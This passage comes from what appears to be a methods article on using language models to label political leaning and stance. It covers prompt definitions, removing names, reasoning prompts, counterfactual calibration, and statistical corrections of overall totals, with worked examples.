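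Both models were small and date from 2024 or earlier, and larger or newer models may follow definitions better. Swapping the definitions of "left" and "right" in the prompt tests whether a model follows them when classifying political leaning. If the labels stay the same, the model is using its own idea of "left", which may include an association between topic and party, and a careful definition will have little effect.

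A definition suited to the carbon tax article might be that an article leans right if it argues for a position more common among Republicans, whatever its subject, and that a report taking no position has no leaning. It is unclear how much such wording helps. In *Prompt Selection Matters*, Abraham, Arnal and Marie (2025) compared prompts for GPT-3.5 on 10,000 ABP articles. A minimal prompt produced 52.8% correct labels, and one with additional explanations produced 47.9%. They also had GPT-3.5 rephrase a prompt over 15 rounds, each time keeping the two versions that did best on 400 labelled articles. The best prompt from this process, a simple question about whether the text belonged to the left, centre or right category, produced 55.4% correct labels.

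A definition that makes a model concentrate on an article's argument could improve the model's labels and still lower its score, because ABP's own labels mostly follow the publisher. These results therefore do not show that definitions make labels worse. Selecting prompts by overall accuracy can also widen the gap in error rates between left-leaning and right-leaning articles. With equal numbers of articles from each side, a prompt that finds 60% of the left-leaning articles and 85% of the right-leaning ones has higher overall accuracy than a prompt that finds 70% of each. A researcher choosing between prompts should compare their recall for each side.

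### Removing names from the text

Models in the Austrian experiment still reacted to party names when prompted not to. Removing the names before labelling is more reliable and may reduce accuracy only a little. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced real politicians' names with invented ones, the sentiment labels became slightly more accurate for most combinations of model and language.

A text can reveal its author without naming anyone. After Yeste and colleagues removed identifying names from posts, a simple keyword search still marked 46% of them as implausible for at least one of the three Spanish party leaders. For example, a post written on behalf of the government could only come from Pedro Sánchez.

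In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, the model GLM-4.7 could still name both countries in 45% of cases about active conflicts when the researchers replaced only the country names. When they also replaced capitals, leaders, nationalities and well-known places, the figure fell to 10%. For party politics, a similar procedure would have to cover slogans, party leaders and the names of well-known bills.

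The more a researcher removes from a text, the harder it becomes to understand. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), on detecting evasive answers by politicians, describes two ways to replace personal names. One uses the same placeholder for everybody, which makes it impossible to tell who criticised whom in a sentence about two politicians. The other gives each person a numbered placeholder, which keeps them apart. Even careful masking can remove useful knowledge. In *Poli-Bias*, masking slightly changed the scores that models gave, and the researchers could not tell whether it had stopped the models from using a prejudice or relevant facts about the countries.

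Masking also doesn't address associations with a topic. A model could label the carbon tax article "left" even if the article mentioned no party, and removing the word "climate" would remove the article's subject.

### Reasoning before answering

Many prompts ask a model to explain its reasoning before giving a label. Abraham and colleagues tested this by adding a request for reasoning to the explanations in the prompt above. GPT-3.5 labelled 47.9% of the ABP articles correctly with either prompt. On Reddit posts from liberal and conservative forums, reasoning raised its accuracy from 72.3% to 73.9%.

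Reasoning has not made models' opinions reliably more neutral either. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models survey questions on 20 subjects, with and without a request to reason first. They scored the strength of each answer from 0 (neutral) to 1 (extreme). Reasoning raised the average strength for six models, including GPT-4o (from 0.45 to 0.64), and lowered it for four, including Llama 3.3 70B (from 0.79 to 0.69). This study measured the leaning models express, not the labels they assign, and neither study examined whether reasoning makes errors on left- and right-leaning text more equal. Reasoning could even reinforce a topic effect, as might happen in the Media Bias Detector, where GPT-4o gives its reasons before a score.

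### Training a second model to correct the first

*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* describes a correction that works with models available only through an interface. The researchers measure bias by how much recall varies between the labels "for", "against" and "neutral":

s = √[(1/K) Σ (r_k − r̄)²],

where K is the number of labels, r_k is the recall for label k in percent, and r̄ is the average recall. They average s over targets, such as Hillary Clinton or abortion, to measure target bias, and over positive, neutral and negative texts to measure sentiment bias. Unlike the two indices above, this measure penalises a model that gives every text the same label. With three labels, such a model has recalls of 100, 0 and 0, so s = 47. A model that labels at random still scores about zero, so this measure also needs an accuracy figure beside it.

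The correction, called counterfactual calibration, has three steps:

1. The language model receives a text, a target and four worked examples, and gives a stance with its reasons.
2. The researchers train a much smaller model, RoBERTa, to predict the correct stance from the text and the language model's answer and reasons.
3. They add altered copies of the training texts, written by GPT-3.5. Some copies change the wording and tone but keep the stance, so the label stays the same. Others reverse the stance with as few changes as possible, so the label changes too.

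Suppose a training text reads "A carbon tax would ruin thousands of families." A copy with a different tone might be "Families will thrive without a carbon tax", which still opposes the tax. A copy with the opposite stance might be "A carbon tax would rescue thousands of families." Training on both copies teaches RoBERTa that a cheerful tone doesn't imply support, and that a small change in the argument can reverse the stance even when the rest of the text stays the same.

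The table gives results for SemEval2016, the collection of tweets described earlier. F1 is the average for the labels "for" and "against".

| Model | Sentiment bias | Target bias | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 with worked examples | 18.1 | 13.5 | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5, calibrated | 11.3 | 7.7 | 76.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with worked examples | 27.5 | 27.6 | 68.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, calibrated | 9.6 | 5.5 | 73.8% |

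Calibration reduced both kinds of bias and improved F1, so the lower bias did not come from avoiding difficult labels. Changing only the prompt was less reliable. Telling GPT-3.5 to disregard any attitude towards the target lowered its target bias only slightly, from 22.6 to 21.9. Worked examples with reasoning lowered it to 13.5 but raised Llama 2's target bias from 17.6 to 27.6.

The altered copies matter most for targets that were not in the training data. On such targets in SemEval2016, uncalibrated GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 71.5%. Calibration without the copies reduced this to 61.4%, presumably because RoBERTa had learned patterns specific to the training targets. With the copies, F1 was 72.5%, slightly better than with no calibration. The gain was larger on VAST, a collection with many more targets, where F1 rose from 70.1% to 80.0%.

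The method needs labelled examples, and any slant in those labels or in GPT-3.5's rewriting can carry over into the correction. The tests used models from 2023 and early 2024 and measured bias by target and tone rather than by political side.

### Correcting the totals after labelling

Researchers often need only an overall figure, such as the share of a newspaper's articles that leans left, or the change in that share after an election. In that case they can leave the model's errors in individual labels, estimate how large those errors are, and adjust the overall figure.

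Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning articles, and a model finds 60 of the first group and 75 of the second. The newspaper seems to favour the right by 15 articles, although it is perfectly balanced. If the researcher knows that the model's recall is 0.60 for left-leaning and 0.75 for right-leaning articles, dividing each count by its recall removes the error:

60/0.60 = 100 and 75/0.75 = 100.

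This simple division works only if the model never puts a left or right label on the wrong article. In the invented test of 300 articles in the first section, the model had the same two recalls but also mislabelled some centre articles and confused the two sides. It gave 75 "left" labels and 90 "right" labels in total. Dividing these by recall gives 125 and 120, both too high. To correct for all the errors, let L, C and R be the true numbers of left, centre and right articles and solve

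- 0.60L + 0.10C + 0.05R = 75
- 0.35L + 0.80C + 0.20R = 135
- 0.05L + 0.10C + 0.75R = 90

The solution is 100 of each. The numbers on the left are the shares of each group that receive a given label, and the researcher has to estimate them from articles that people have labelled. With only 50 labelled left-leaning articles, an estimated recall of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.14. The corrected count, 60/0.60 = 100, could then be anywhere from about 81 to 129.

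The recall must also apply to the newspaper in question. If the model finds 80% of its left-leaning articles because they are unusually outspoken, dividing by a general recall of 0.60 turns 100 articles into 133. It is therefore safer to draw the hand-labelled sample at random from the articles under study. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, recommend a method that does this, called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The estimated share of left-leaning articles is

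(1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ],

where f(X) is 1 if the model labels an article left and 0 otherwise, and Y is the same for the human label. The first sum covers all N articles and the second covers the n hand-labelled ones.

For example, a model labels 30% of 10,000 articles left. People label a random 500 of them and find that 38% lean left, while the model's figure for the same 500 is 29%. The model's share is 9 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 30 + 9 = 39%. Its margin of error is

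1.96 √(σ_f²/N + σ_e²/n),

where σ_f² is the variance of the model's labels and σ_e² is the variance of its errors, f − Y. If the model missed 60 left-leaning articles in the sample and wrongly labelled 15 others left, the margin is 3.4 points. Using the 500 human labels alone gives 38% with a margin of 4.3 points. The model's 10,000 labels are therefore worth about 270 additional human labels. A more accurate model would be worth more, because its errors would vary less.

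A researcher comparing outlets has to estimate the model's error separately for each one, because a single correction for the whole collection doesn't remove false differences between them. Suppose 40% of the articles in each of two equally large newspapers lean left, but the model labels 30% as left-leaning in one and 38% in the other. The average error is 6 points, and adding 6 to both figures gives 36% and 44%, so the false gap of 8 points remains.

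Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a more general method, design-based supervised learning, for analyses that relate labels to features such as outlet, party or year. It first trains a predictor g on the hand-labelled texts, using the language model's label and other information about each text. It then replaces every label with

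Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g),

where R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for hand-labelling. To avoid testing g on its own training data, the method splits the texts into groups and predicts each group with a version of g trained on the others.

The formula can produce odd values for single texts. Suppose 20 similar articles all lean left, g is 0.3 for each, and a person labels one of them. The hand-labelled article gets 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 14.3, and the other 19 keep 0.3. The 20 values average (14.3 + 5.7)/20 = 1, which is correct even though g was badly wrong. In general, R/π averages 1, so g cancels out of the average and only Y remains. The researcher then uses Ỹ in place of the label in an ordinary regression.

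Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In a misinformation dataset, a language model labelled 77.6% of texts correctly, but the uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 points, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its interval contained the true value 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. In a hate speech dataset where the model was right only 35.9% of the time, the correction still removed the bias, but the typical error was 3.6 points, compared with 3.7 for the human labels alone, so the model barely reduced the need for human labels.

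Both methods require a random sample in which every text had a known chance of selection. Hand-labelling only the doubtful or interesting cases, without recording each text's chance of selection, does not meet this requirement. The full collection also has to exist before sampling. A dashboard that labels news as it arrives therefore needs new human labels from time to time, since recall may change with the news or with an update to the model.

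The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. If the coders share a political slant, it will adjust the totals to match that slant, and hiring more coders like them will only narrow the margin of error around a biased estimate. Halterman and Keith found a related problem in simulated protest data when the codebook didn't specify whether violent events counted. The corrected estimates stayed biased however accurate the model was. A codebook that doesn't specify whether a neutral article on climate counts as "left" would cause the same problem. As a check, Halterman and Keith suggest that two experts working separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. The people who labelled web documents for Ceron and colleagues came close to that level of agreement on environmental protection but not on financial policy.

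Finally, these methods correct totals and averages, not individual labels. They can show that a newspaper is balanced overall, but a reader who opens its article against a carbon tax will still see the incorrect label "left".
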